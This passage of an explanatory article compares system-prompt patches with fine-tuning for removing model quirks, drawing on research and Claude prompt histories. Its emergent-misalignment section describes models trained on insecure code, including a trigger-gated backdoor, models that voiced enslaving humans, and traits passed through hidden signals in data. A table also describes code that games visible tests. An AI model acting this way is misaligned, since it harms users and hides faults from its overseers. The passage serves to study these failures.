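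The test involved adding a concept, so the figures may not apply to removing a quirk. But they show that a change made by training can fade as a conversation gets longer. A developer who trains away "Certainly" should include long conversations in the training examples and test late replies separately.

### Among many other instructions

A prompt patch usually shares its prompt with other rules. Mu and colleagues collected system prompts from two public libraries of custom chatbots and found an average of 5.1 guardrails (rules that a tester can mark as kept or broken) in each. Prompts for agents are longer. Those in *AGENTIF* (2025) average 1,723 words and about 11.9 constraints, and compliance generally falls as the length or the number of constraints rises.

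To isolate the effect of the number of rules, Mu and colleagues added between one and twenty rules of the form "if this happens, output that text" to the system prompt of a real adventure game. The rules did not conflict, and the test messages contained no tricks. The models followed a few rules reasonably well, but their pass rates approached zero as the number of rules grew.

In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) tested many more instructions, though simpler ones. Their benchmark, IFScale, has a model write a business report that includes up to 500 specified words. When given all 500, the best of 20 models included 68% of them. Some models were nearly perfect up to 150 words or more and then declined, some declined steadily, and others dropped quickly to a low level. With 150 to 200 words, models were more likely to miss those late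 in the list. With more words, this difference shrank because the models missed words throughout the list.

Those limits are already out of date. Arize, a company that sells monitoring tools for AI systems, reran the test in 2026 and reported the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions in one year*. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words in lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half at that length, and DeepSeek V4 Pro missed nearly half at 2,000. The result comes from a company blog, and the experiment used only 92 calls to GPT-5.5, but the improvement is too large for sampling error to explain.

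GPT-5.5 looks much weaker in Vasileva's (2026) *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*. Once there were seven constraints, it met all of them less than half the time, and 12 of the 15 models fell below half with three or fewer. The two tests measure different things. IFScale gives credit for each word from a list that the model includes in a long report, and the model can work them in one after another. Vasileva's constraints include exact paragraph counts and limits on word length, which the model has to track throughout the text, and the whole reply fails if it misses one.

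The more patches a prompt contains, the less often all of them work. If ten patches each work in 98% of replies and fail independently, all ten work in only 82%. Vasileva found that failures were nearly independent, so rearranging or pairing the rules did little good. Planning before writing did not help either, and allowing up to five attempts raised the limit by only one or two constraints. But the average success rates hide large differences between models. With eight constraints, models met each one about 41% of the time and all eight 5.7% of the time. If each constraint had the same independent 41% chance, models would meet all eight only 0.08% of the time. The actual figure is higher, probably because it averages strong models with weak ones.

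Models may follow a short ban more reliably under this load than most other instructions. In Vasileva's test, avoiding a letter was one of three types of constraint that models followed almost as well when others were added. Kutomanov reports a similar result for models that had to follow rules while solving harder and harder tasks. Compliance with prohibitions hardly fell, while compliance with rules about the end of the reply fell by up to 50%. However, when Mu and colleagues added lists of banned words to their system prompts, the tests became much harder for two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. A prompt with one ban on goblins is probably safer than one that has accumulated bans on fifty expressions.

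### When the user wants something else

Conflict with a user is a different problem, because the model may notice the instruction but follow the user instead. Mu and colleagues wrote 239 test cases for 14 system prompts based on real ones. In some cases, the user asked the model to break a rule. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct passed 47.3% of the 239 cases. It passed 61.9% of a second set, which used examples of an unrelated task, such as translation, to distract it from its system prompt.

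The researchers then trained the model to follow system prompts more reliably. They collected 1,850 real prompts, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write messages that fitted or challenged the prompts' rules, and used GPT-4o's replies for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For direct preference optimisation (DPO), they paired GPT-4o's replies with worse ones from a smaller model that often ignored the prompt. With both stages and some other training data, pass rates rose to 66.9% on the conflict tests and 81.0% on the distraction tests. This training made the model better at obeying whatever the system prompt contained, rather than correcting a particular habit, so it would strengthen every patch at once.

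Another technique strengthens an instruction without changing the weights. Classifier-free guidance runs the model twice, with and without the system prompt, and exaggerates the difference between the two sets of probabilities:

new probability ∝ p(without) × [p(with) / p(without)]^γ

γ sets how strongly the technique amplifies the instruction's effect, and γ = 1 is ordinary prompting. Suppose the model opens with "Certainly" 25% of the time without the instruction and 2% with it. With γ = 1.5, the rate falls to about 0.5%. The technique raised Llama 3.1 8B's pass rate on the distraction tests from 61.9% to 78.8%, but it gave little or no help after DPO. Li and colleagues had earlier found that it worked very well in the first round of a conversation and then lost much of its advantage.

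### Whether naming a word makes it more likely

An instruction not to mention goblins puts the word "goblins" into the model's input, and language models tend to repeat words from their input. *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024) reports that mentioning a topic in the prompt makes a model more likely to bring it up, even when the prompt says not to. Bans can still work despite this effect. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o obeyed a single ban on certain keywords 95% of the time and a ban on commas every time.

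*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined cases in which a model said a word it had been told not to say. In about 40% of these failures, the instruction lowered the word's probability by more than 10 percentage points. In another 33% it made little difference, and in the remaining 27% it raised the probability. These are shares of the failures, so they don't show how often a ban raises the probability overall. Failures were rare when the word was unlikely even without the ban, but in those that occurred, the ban had typically raised the probability.

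A system prompt reaches every conversation, including those in which the quirk would never have appeared. A ban on mentioning goblins can prevent many mentions if the model would otherwise have made them in 10% of its replies to playful questions. But in a conversation about tax, where the chance was 0.01%, the ban can hardly lower it and might slightly raise it. The total effect depends on how common each kind of conversation is.

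The study suggests forbidding a category instead of naming the word, for example by banning all cities instead of "Paris". This avoids reminding the model of the word but forbids more than the developer wanted. OpenAI's line against goblins both names creatures and forbids a category, and nobody has published a test of whether naming them helps or harms. Some of the laboratory evidence may not carry over to real conversations. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025), another study of this rebound effect, acknowledges that it measured probabilities instead of complete replies and covered only single-token English words.

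### ChatGPT's em dashes

*Suppressing Pink Elephants* also describes a way to make bans work better. The researchers trained models on artificial examples of the general task "don't talk about X", where X could be any topic named in the prompt. A developer can then forbid a new topic without retraining the model, but only because the earlier training taught it how to respond to a ban.

An instruction may not correct a quirk if the model has not learned to follow instructions well enough, as happened with ChatGPT's em dashes. Users had long complained that the dashes made its writing look machine-made. Some added a rule against them in the custom instructions, a setting for standing preferences, but ChatGPT used to ignore it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen if you tell it not to use em dashes*. On November 14, 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that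 the rule now worked. The company confirmed this in a post of its own, Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence* reports.

The same instruction could therefore produce different results before and after the change, so a clear instruction was not enough. Better training is the most likely explanation, but Altman didn't say in his post what OpenAI changed. The company could also have altered how ChatGPT presents custom instructions to the model. He gave no figures for how often the instruction now works.

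Em dashes are also harder to suppress than goblins because a reply has more places where one would fit. Suppose there are 20 such places, and the instruction prevents an em dash 99% of the time at each. Only 82% of replies will contain no em dashes. A goblin might fit in one or two places in a reply, so the same reliability would leave about 98% or 99% of replies without one.

The change OpenAI announced left the default the same for users who had not added the rule. Digital Trends reported that the rule worked when users added it in their settings, but might not work reliably when they asked for it in a conversation. The fix therefore depended on the model's training, where the user put the instruction, and whether the user knew about the option.

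### Across products and new models

A prompt patch works only where the developer includes it, so Anthropic's prompts for its apps do not help a company that uses the API. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) used an automated search to find unintended behaviours that Claude models had learned from their training data, then repeated the search with Anthropic's published system prompts in place. The prompts greatly reduced the failures, a benefit that API customers might miss, but did not eliminate them. The study could not determine whether particular instructions suppressed the behaviours or whether simply having a long, detailed prompt did.

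A correction made by fine-tuning applies in every product that uses the corrected weights, but it does not automatically carry over to the next model. If the developer trains that model from an earlier set of weights, the correction survives only if its examples or rewards are included in the new training.

A developer can copy an instruction to a new model in seconds but needs to test it again, because the new model may respond differently. The instruction might be unnecessary, or the new model might take it too literally. Newer models also do not always follow instructions better. In the IFScale tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet included 52.7% of 500 required words, while the newer Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 included 44.6% and 42.9%.

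When a developer switches models during a conversation, the old model's replies can also affect the new one. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) had one model continue conversations that another had started. Even a switch at the final turn caused measurable changes, and the models' separate scores did not predict them. A strong first model could help a weaker second one because its replies served as examples of how to follow the rules. It seems possible that a corrected model could also copy a quirk, such as mentioning goblins, from its predecessor's replies, but the study did not test this.

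### When later training undoes a fix

Developers and their customers often keep training a model after a correction. In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a chatbot on ordinary, harmless data could weaken its trained refusal of dangerous requests. Training adjusts weights that many behaviours share, so new examples can weaken a correction without contradicting it.

In a newer example, Mu and colleagues gave three finished chatbots from Meta more SFT on about 151,000 examples chosen to improve how the models handled system prompts. All three scored higher on a separate test of following rules, but they became much easier to distract from their system prompts. Adding DPO made them harder to distract than they had been before the extra SFT.

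| Distraction tests passed | Before | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 53.6% | 35.3% | 80.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 61.9% | 29.2% | 81.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 46.6% | 38.3% | 72.0% |

One possible reason is that about 87% of the SFT examples had only one exchange, while half of the distraction tests had several. The result matters for both kinds of fix, because models also learn to follow system prompts through training. Further training can therefore weaken a prompt patch even if its wording stays the same.

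No comparable measurement exists for a corrected quirk. But the rise in OLMo 3's sycophancy during training, and the hidden abilities that Jain and colleagues brought back, suggest that any further training could undo a correction. A customer could directly restore a quirk by fine-tuning the corrected model on old chat logs that contain it. A developer can reduce the risk by keeping some of the correction examples in all later training and measuring how often the quirk appears after each stage.

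The table shows what can end or weaken each fix. The entries on long conversations and later training are based partly on tests of other behaviours, because few researchers have followed a corrected quirk for long.

| Event | Prompt patch | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation becomes long | Often weakens; repeating the instruction helps | Can weaken, especially if the training examples were short |
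| The developer adds many other instructions | The model may miss it, though short bans seem to hold fairly well | Continues, but needs a new test if the prompt differs from those used in training |
| Somebody uses the model without the system prompt | Ends immediately | Continues |
| The developer or a customer trains the model further | The text stays, but the model may follow it less | May weaken or disappear |
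| The developer returns to weights from before the correction | Continues if the prompt stays and the older model follows it | Ends |
| The developer releases a new model | Easy to copy, but may fail or be unnecessary | Ends unless the new model inherits the corrected weights or its training includes the correction |

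## What each fix breaks elsewhere

A fix that lasts for months can still do more harm than the quirk did if it spoils replies that were fine before. Fine-tuning can change a model's answers on subjects absent from the training examples. An instruction can also affect unrelated replies, but a developer can find the line responsible and delete it.

### Why a narrow update spreads

The effects of fine-tuning spread to other behaviours partly because different behaviours depend on the same weights. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested this on two open models with 7 and 8 billion weights. They set 1,000 weights to zero, about one in ten million, choosing ones whose removal they expected to reduce sycophantic replies without disturbing ordinary answers. The models then gave in to users less often, even on new questions with new wording, and did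 about as well as before on tests of reading, facts and coding. But they also accepted fewer corrections from experts, reference works and tools, including correct ones, although the researchers had not used any examples of such corrections to choose the weights.

A new selection of 1,000 weights, using only examples in which a reliable source influenced the answer, shared about a third of its weights with the original selection for sycophancy. Repeating the sycophancy selection with fresh examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%. Sycophancy and reliance on reliable sources therefore share some of their weights but not all of them.

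Training data can also fit more than one lesson. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained Google's small Gemma 2B model on conversations in which a user proposes an answer for the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The assistant praises the user, confirms the answer and works through the problem. Because the user is right in every example, the replies fit both "confirm correct answers" and "agree with the user", and the trained model learned to agree with wrong answers too. Short, blunt corrections for "Certainly" are similarly ambiguous, because they fit both "drop the word" and "be blunt".

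### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025, researchers reported that training a model to write faulty code made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. A misaligned model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by recommending violence.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each, a user asked for help and the reply was code with a security flaw, with no comment or warning. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of ordinary questions, compared with 0% for the original model. For example, it said AI should enslave humans, and it suggested a hitman to a user who was fed up with her husband.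 The rate of misaligned answers was about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1.

The researchers trained three other models as controls. One learned from secure code, and another learned to comply with harmful requests. The third learned from the same insecure code, but with requests that explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching. None became misaligned in the same broad way. The third control is the most informative because only the requests differed. The researchers therefore suspect that the model learns from the intention its training replies seem to show. Secretly adding a flaw to code suggests an intention to harm the user, which is absent when the user asked for insecure code.

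In *Emergent Misalignment*, models learned to write insecure code only when a request contained a particular trigger. They became misaligned only when the trigger was present, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

Even lists of numbers can have this effect. The researchers had GPT-4o continue number sequences under a hidden instruction to be "evil and misaligned", then left the instruction out of the training data. The sequences often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and models trained on them became misaligned. Numbers from a model without the instruction caused almost no misalignment. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a stricter version, in which a misaligned GPT-4.1 wrote the sequences and a filter removed 34 further suspicious numbers. Training on the remaining sequences could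 still make a model misaligned. Developers who use a model to write correction examples therefore risk passing on its unwanted traits without noticing, as with the neutral data that passed on sycophancy.

Later work suggests that training on insecure code can make models misaligned, but less generally than the first results implied. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models with up to 671 billion weights. They wrote 240 neutral sentence openings for the models to complete, and compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned in both training runs, and three more did in one. They also note that the original 20% misalignment rate came from eight questions chosen because the answers were interesting.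 On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

Training on other data can affect smaller models more strongly. Betley and colleagues cite work in which bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips produced misalignment rates of up to 40%, in models with as few as 0.5 billion weights. The 12 open models might have looked less resistant if Schreiber and Goldstein had used that data in the main test.

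All of the data that made models misaligned was harmful or came from a model that researchers had told or trained to misbehave. A developer correcting "Certainly" would train on good replies, so a closer comparison is the control model trained on secure code, which did not become broadly misaligned. The experiments are therefore weak evidence that an ordinary correction will make a model malicious, but better evidence that a model can learn a general disposition from narrow examples, which the developer may not have intended. Harmless training can also carry risk. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which ordinary fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51% in one class of models.

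Stopping the training early may prevent some of the damage, but the evidence conflicts. Betley and colleagues tracked a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model during training and concluded that coding skill and misalignment were too closely linked for early stopping to be a simple remedy. Schreiber and Goldstein found that in five of seven affected runs, they could stop before misalignment appeared and keep at least 90% of the new skill. In one DeepSeek run, the model had learned 93.3% of the skill after eight of 40 steps. However, they counted a model as safe if its misalignment was not statistically significant, so a model with a small increase could still pass. Under adversarial prompts, one of the models they stopped early behaved much like the fully trained version.

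Mixing in ordinary examples may help more. Betley and colleagues describe a study in which at least 75% of the examples had to contain insecure code before the model became misaligned. Further training on a small number of good examples reduced the misalignment, even when those examples came from another subject. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to reverse misalignment almost at once, but largely because the good and bad replies differed in length. When the lengths were matched, the models could still become misaligned, recover and become misaligned again. A developer who mixes data should therefore check that the good and bad replies don't differ in some irrelevant way.

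### Training a model to be warmer

An experiment with a harmless goal is a better guide to ordinary corrections. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and told GPT-4o to make them warmer without changing the meaning or the facts. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies. The models' error rate on factual and medical questions rose by an average of 7.43 percentage points.

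The increase in errors depended on what else the user had written. The warm models' error rate was 11.9 percentage points higher than the originals' when the user expressed sadness, and 11 points higher when the user stated a wrong belief. General tests would not have revealed most of this. Four of the five models did about as well as before on MMLU's multiple-choice questions, and all five refused harmful requests about as often.

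To test whether any change of style would have had the same effect, the researchers rewrote the same replies in a cold, direct style and trained three of the models on them. The resulting error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning itself was probably not the cause. This is mildly reassuring for a developer who wants to remove flattery, because removing it moves the style towards the colder one, which did little harm.

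The study also tested three of the original models with the warmth instructions as a system prompt. Accuracy fell in some of these tests too, by up to 14 percentage points for one model when the user stated a wrong belief. But the losses were generally smaller than after fine-tuning and varied more between models and tasks. The comparison is useful because both methods had the same goal, but it is fair only if they made the replies equally warm. If the prompt made the models less warm than fine-tuning did, we would expect less damage.

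### Over-correction

Making a model resist its users can also teach it to reject valid corrections. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* measured both behaviours in four open models. If a model's first answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one and asked whether the model was sure. If the first answer was wrong, the model received a note with evidence for the right one. A good fix makes the model yield less in the first case but still change its answer in the second.

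The researchers used direct preference optimisation (DPO) with three sets of examples. The first trained the model to keep a right answer under pressure, the second to accept evidence, and the third combined the two. The table shows the changes for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points.

| Training examples | Fact checking: yields to pressure | Fact checking: accepts evidence | Questions on obscure subjects: yields to pressure | Questions on obscure subjects: accepts evidence |
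|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resist pressure | −32.9 | −53.7 | −41.9 | +9.6 |
| Accept evidence | +4.2 | −12.5 | −26.4 | +11.5 |
| Both | −26.4 | +0.9 | −46.9 | +13.5 |

In fact checking, training the model only to resist pressure made it much less likely to correct its mistakes when shown evidence. Suppose users press the model whenever it is right and bring evidence whenever it is wrong. If it is right in a fraction a of these conversations, the training prevents an average of 0.329a errors per conversation and causes 0.537(1 − a), so it does more good than harm only if a is above about 62%. But on the obscure subjects, the same kind of training improved both resistance to pressure and response to evidence, so over-correction isn't inevitable.

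Training on both kinds of example removed most of the harm for this model but left a trade-off on one of the four datasets. The other models did worse in some cases. Training Qwen3-8B to resist pressure made it yield more often on all four datasets, and training on both kinds of example still caused a trade-off on three.

*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports similar damage from supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In its test, a simulated user tentatively suggested the right answers to 1,000 questions that the models had first answered wrongly. Models fine-tuned on anti-sycophancy data accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of these suggestions. Models trained with reinforcement learning (RL) to reason better accepted 64.8% to 79.6%, and this training also reduced sycophancy.

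Wei and colleagues found that their training against sycophancy worked best when they removed from the examples any claims the model couldn't already identify as true or false. If a model can already identify a sum as false, the training can teach it to say so even when the user disagrees. Otherwise, the same kind of example may only teach it to disagree with the user.

Instructions can over-correct as well. Shapira and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models system prompts against sycophancy that mentioned only the user. The models then followed the user's suggestions less often, but also those of experts, textbooks and tools, and the two decreases had a correlation of 0.87. Even without such a prompt, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer in 21% of cases and a reliable source's in 27%, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's in 78% and the source's in 98%. Opus 5 would look much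 better than Sonnet 5 on a test of sycophancy alone, even though the suggestion was right on half of the questions.

The connection between sycophancy and self-correction may come partly from how researchers test it. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), the two fall together when a model has to stop before it has finished reasoning, but not when it has room to reason. A developer who tests a fix with one-word answers might therefore see a trade-off that longer replies would avoid.

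### Forgetting

Training can also make a model worse at tasks it used to do well, which researchers call forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much a model forgets after RL and after SFT. They trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, varying the settings so that they could compare models that had learned the new task equally well. They then tested the models on unrelated skills such as programming and following instructions. RL left these skills almost unchanged, while SFT weakened them. In mathematics, even a small gain from SFT came with a sharp loss on the unrelated skills.

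The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's replies on the new task had moved from the original model's. The size of the change in the weights did not reliably predict forgetting. The researchers measured the shift in replies with the KL divergence, calculated as the average of log(P_original/P_new) over replies from the original model. This is the opposite direction from the formula in the section on what each fix changes.

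Two corrections can be equally effective but change the model by different amounts. In an invented example, both reduce the share of responses that open with "Certainly" to 1%.

| Opening | Original model | Correction A | Correction B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Certainly" | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| "Here is" | 45% | 59.4% | 95% |
| Other plain openings | 30% | 39.6% | 4% |
| KL divergence from the original | 0 | 0.60 | 1.07 |

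Correction A keeps the old ratio between the acceptable openings, as RL tends to do when they earn equal rewards. SFT moves the model towards the replies the developer supplies, so if another writer or model wrote all of those replies, the result may look like correction B.

To check whether distance from the original model mattered more than the training method, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small image classifier to label digits as odd or even. Any even label counted as right for an even digit, so many solutions were correct. They calculated the correct solution closest to the original model and used its labels for SFT. The classifier forgot less after this training than after RL. In another test, SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model caused no more forgetting than RL.

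A developer can apply this result by measuring the KL divergence on the correction examples, penalising it during training, or having the model itself write the good replies. Shenfeld and colleagues didn't use such a penalty in their RL runs. They studied new skills in small models, so it is unknown how much these methods would help when correcting a verbal habit. Even if RL causes less forgetting, a reward can still spread a quirk, as when RL spread the goblin habit beyond the Nerdy personality.

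LoRA trains few values, which should limit both how much it disturbs other skills and how much the model learns. But a small change to the weights can still cause a large change in behaviour. Ibrahim and colleagues used LoRA with a rank of only 8 for their four open models, and all four became less accurate. Betley and colleagues cite work in which a single rank-one addition was enough to cause emergent misalignment.

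### Asking for the fault during training

When good data are hard to find, a developer may have to train on replies that teach a useful skill along with a fault. Wichers and colleagues tested a remedy called inoculation prompting. The developer writes an instruction that asks for the fault and adds it to every request in the training data, leaving the replies unchanged. After training, the developer uses the model without the instruction.

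This works because training changes the model most when an example is unexpected. Suppose a model agrees with wrong answers 5% of the time, and its probability of doing so, p, depends on a score z, as in the earlier training example. With a learning rate of 1, training on a reply that shows the fault raises z by 1 − p. With an ordinary request, p is 0.05, so z rises by 0.95 and the rate of agreeing with wrong answers grows from 5% to about 12%. Now suppose an instruction to agree raises p to 0.9. Training on the same reply then raises z by only 0.1. If that change carries over in full to ordinary requests, the rate for those requests rises only to about 5.5%.

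The real mechanism is surely more complicated, but the explanation fits one of the main findings. Instructions that produced more of the fault before training usually prevented it better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. It also fits the third control in the study of insecure code, where an explicit request for flawed code prevented misalignment.

Wichers and colleagues compared inoculation with a method close to a prompt patch, in which they trained the model normally and then added an instruction against the fault.

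| Task and model | Fault in the training replies | Result of inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, Qwen 2 7B | Code that passes the visible test without solving the problem | All four instructions beat the later patch; with two, the model solved more problems than before training |
| Scoring restaurant reviews, Llama 3 8B | Reviews that mention ambiance always score high | The best instruction recovered most of the lost accuracy; the later patch made little difference |
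| Greatest common divisors, Gemma 2B | The user is always right | Most instructions that treated the user as right reduced sycophancy, usually with a small loss of accuracy; the best later patch helped only slightly |
| Replies to Reddit posts, Qwen 2 7B | Persuasive but abusive replies | Four of five instructions reduced abuse more than the later patch, and persuasiveness rose slightly |

Unrelated instructions, such as "Answer in English", worked much less well, so changing the prompt between training and use was not enough. When the data contained no fault, inoculation did not significantly harm performance on the tasks, but it made one model worse at following instructions in general.

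Inoculation is sensitive to wording. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. Instructions to praise the user reduced praise but mostly failed to reduce agreement with wrong answers. The effect may also weaken with longer training. Two of the six models became more likely to show the fault when a user asked for it. In a separate study that Schreiber and Goldstein describe, inoculation lowered emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to 3%, but targeted prompts could bring much of it back.

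Inoculation prevents a habit but does little for a model that already has one. The developer also has to know about the fault beforehand, and OpenAI did not when it rewarded the Nerdy style. Once it had found the goblin habit, it could have kept good replies that mentioned goblins, instead of filtering out those replies, by adding "mention a goblin" to the corresponding requests. Nobody has published a test of this on a verbal habit, and Wichers and colleagues tested only SFT.

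Persona vectors apply the same idea to a model's activations. A persona vector is a direction in the activations that corresponds to a trait, such as sycophancy. Wichers and colleagues summarise 2025 work in which Chen and colleagues add the vector for an unwanted trait during training and remove it when training ends. Because the vector supplies the trait, the weights don't have to change as much to produce it. According to Betley and colleagues, adding or subtracting such vectors can change the level of emergent misalignment, both during training and afterwards. Unlike inoculation, which requires only a change to the training text, this method requires access to the model's activations.

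### Side effects of instructions

A prompt patch cannot make a model forget what it has learned, but it is present in every conversation, even when it is irrelevant. When Murty and colleagues put a rule about the word "bomb" in front of restaurant reviews, it changed more than a third of the answers that should have stayed the same. A length limit that Anthropic added to Claude Code's prompt lowered performance on one evaluation by 3%.

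The extra length is probably not the main problem, at least for short prompts. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) doubled the length of a prompt by repeating it, which raised the average input from 228 to 452 tokens. The score of a 4-billion-weight Qwen model on a test of tool use went from 22.9% to 23.6%. Adding relevant instructions instead, for about the same total length, raised the score to 37.5%. The researchers ran each version once, and scores could vary by up to 3% between runs, so only the second difference is large enough to take seriously.

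An instruction's content can do harm even when it sounds sensible. *The Powerless Noise* (2026) compared prompts for answering questions from supplied documents. One prompt told the model what to return if the evidence was missing. Every model tested was less accurate with that prompt, although the evidence was always there. Llama 2's accuracy fell from 81.3% to 77.3%, and with 14 extra documents it fell from 78.9% to 72.3%. The instruction probably encouraged the models to give that fallback response too often. A system prompt that tells a chatbot how to decline uncertain questions might likewise make it decline some that it could answer.

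These were instructions for a task, and corrections of style may have smaller effects. *Prompt Governance?* (2026), a review of research on system-level instructions, found that many studies report better performance, some find no measurable effect, and some suggest that giving the model a persona makes it perform worse.

An instruction can also bring out a side effect of earlier training. When Betley and colleagues added "Answer with a JSON" to the system prompt, the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code gave more misaligned answers. Asking for answers as Python code had a similar effect on every model trained on that data, including some that had seemed unaffected. The new format resembled the training examples, which made the behaviour learned from them more likely. A developer who tests a fine-tuned model under one system prompt may therefore miss a problem that appears when someone adds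 a harmless-looking line about formatting.

### Undoing the damage

If an instruction does harm, the developer can delete it, and the old behaviour, including the quirk, returns in the next conversation. Conversations already under way may take longer to recover because the model still reads its earlier replies. The developer can also remove one line at a time to find the one causing the harm, as Anthropic did with Claude Code.

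The side effects of fine-tuning are harder to trace. To check whether a group of examples caused the damage, the developer has to retrain the model without them and compare the results. The developer can reverse the training by restoring the earlier weights or, with LoRA, by removing the small set of added weights. Both are quick if the developer has kept the files separate and has not trained the model further. Otherwise, restoring the earlier weights also discards the later training. Subtracting only the correction may not help, because every later step depended on the corrected weights.

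Restoring the old weights removes a correction's side effect, whereas training in the opposite direction may only hide it, just as it may only hide a quirk. A developer should therefore keep the old weights at least until the corrected model has passed tests on subjects outside the correction. If the correction changes the model's tone, those tests should probably include users who are sad or mistaken, because the usual general tests found little wrong in the warmth experiment.

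## Replacing an instruction with training

Developers can use an instruction as a stopgap and delete it once a later model no longer needs it. Askell says Anthropic did this with the instruction about "Certainly". Other lines have since disappeared from Claude's system prompts. Readers often assume that training corrected the habit each line was meant to stop, but the published prompts support this better for some lines than for others. Developers can also deliberately train an instruction's effect into the weights through context distillation.

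### Following lines through the prompts

Anthropic has published the prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024. It now keeps a page for each model, some with several dated entries, so readers can see what changed between models and while a model was in use. Willison keeps copies in a public repository that marks every added or deleted word. The models are named by tier: Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, from smallest to largest, and Fable, added above Opus in June 2026.

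Drew Breunig, who writes about AI and compares each new prompt with the last, sees a regular cycle in which Anthropic notices an unwanted behaviour, adds a short instruction against it, and then trains it out of the next model. Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, similarly reads the prompts as a list of things the model used to do before Anthropic told it to stop.

The histories of four lines show how well this reading holds up.

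| Instruction | Present in | Removed by | In November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count letters one by one; check classic puzzles for changes | Claude 3.7 | Claude 4, May 2025 | Absent from the prompts for Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 |
| Never open with praise | Claude 4 and Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Absent from both |
| Avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward" | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7, April 2026 | Present in both |
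| Donald Trump is the current president | Claude 3.7 to Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7, April 2026 | Present for Opus 4.6, absent for Opus 5 |

### Letter counting and classic puzzles

The prompt for Claude 3.7 included an instruction to count words, letters and characters by giving each one a number. It also included an instruction to quote every condition of a classic puzzle before solving it, in case the puzzle was a new variant. Both addressed well-known mistakes. Language models used to miscount the Rs in "strawberry", and they often gave the standard answer to an altered riddle.

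Both lines were gone when Claude 4 came out in May 2025. Breunig found that the new model answered the strawberry question correctly and concluded that Anthropic was "almost certainly" handling the old problems through reinforcement learning (RL).

Willison tested both lines, with mixed results. Claude Sonnet 4 counted the Rs correctly in the app and also through the API, where Anthropic's system prompt does not apply, so it did not need a hidden instruction. He then tried an altered version of the riddle about a surgeon who can't operate on a boy because the boy is the surgeon's son. In the traditional version, the surgeon is the boy's mother. Willison's version said outright that the surgeon was the father, which left nothing to solve, but Sonnet 4 replied that the boy must have two fathers. It made the same mistake with and without Anthropic's prompt. When Willison put the old puzzle instruction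 back, the model still failed until he had prodded it several more times.

The strawberry result is weak evidence of a trained fix. Two correct answers could be luck, and the question is so famous that the training text probably contained the answer. A tester would learn more by asking about a few hundred less familiar words.

The riddle shows that Anthropic removed an instruction even though the fault remained. Since the instruction didn't correct the new model, deleting it did little harm. A line can therefore disappear because it has stopped working, which is nearly the opposite of what Breunig inferred. He also wrote that Anthropic had removed all the hotfixes in the 3.7 prompt, but his own list of them includes the line about the president, which was still in Claude 4's prompt.

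### Opening with praise

Anthropic added a rule to Claude 4's prompt against starting a reply by calling a question or idea "good, great, fascinating, profound, excellent, or any other positive adjective". Breunig linked the rule to the sycophantic GPT-4o update, which OpenAI had released about a month earlier. He thought the update came too late for Anthropic to train Claude 4 against the same fault, so the company used the prompt instead.

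Of the prompts Anthropic had published by late October 2025, the one for Opus 4.1 (released in August) contains the ban, but those for Sonnet 4.5 (September) and Haiku 4.5 (October) do not. jsynowiec's *Evolution of Claude's System Prompts* says the ban was removed from the Opus prompts in November 2025. That date is uncertain because an AI agent wrote the analysis and its publisher did not verify most of the findings.

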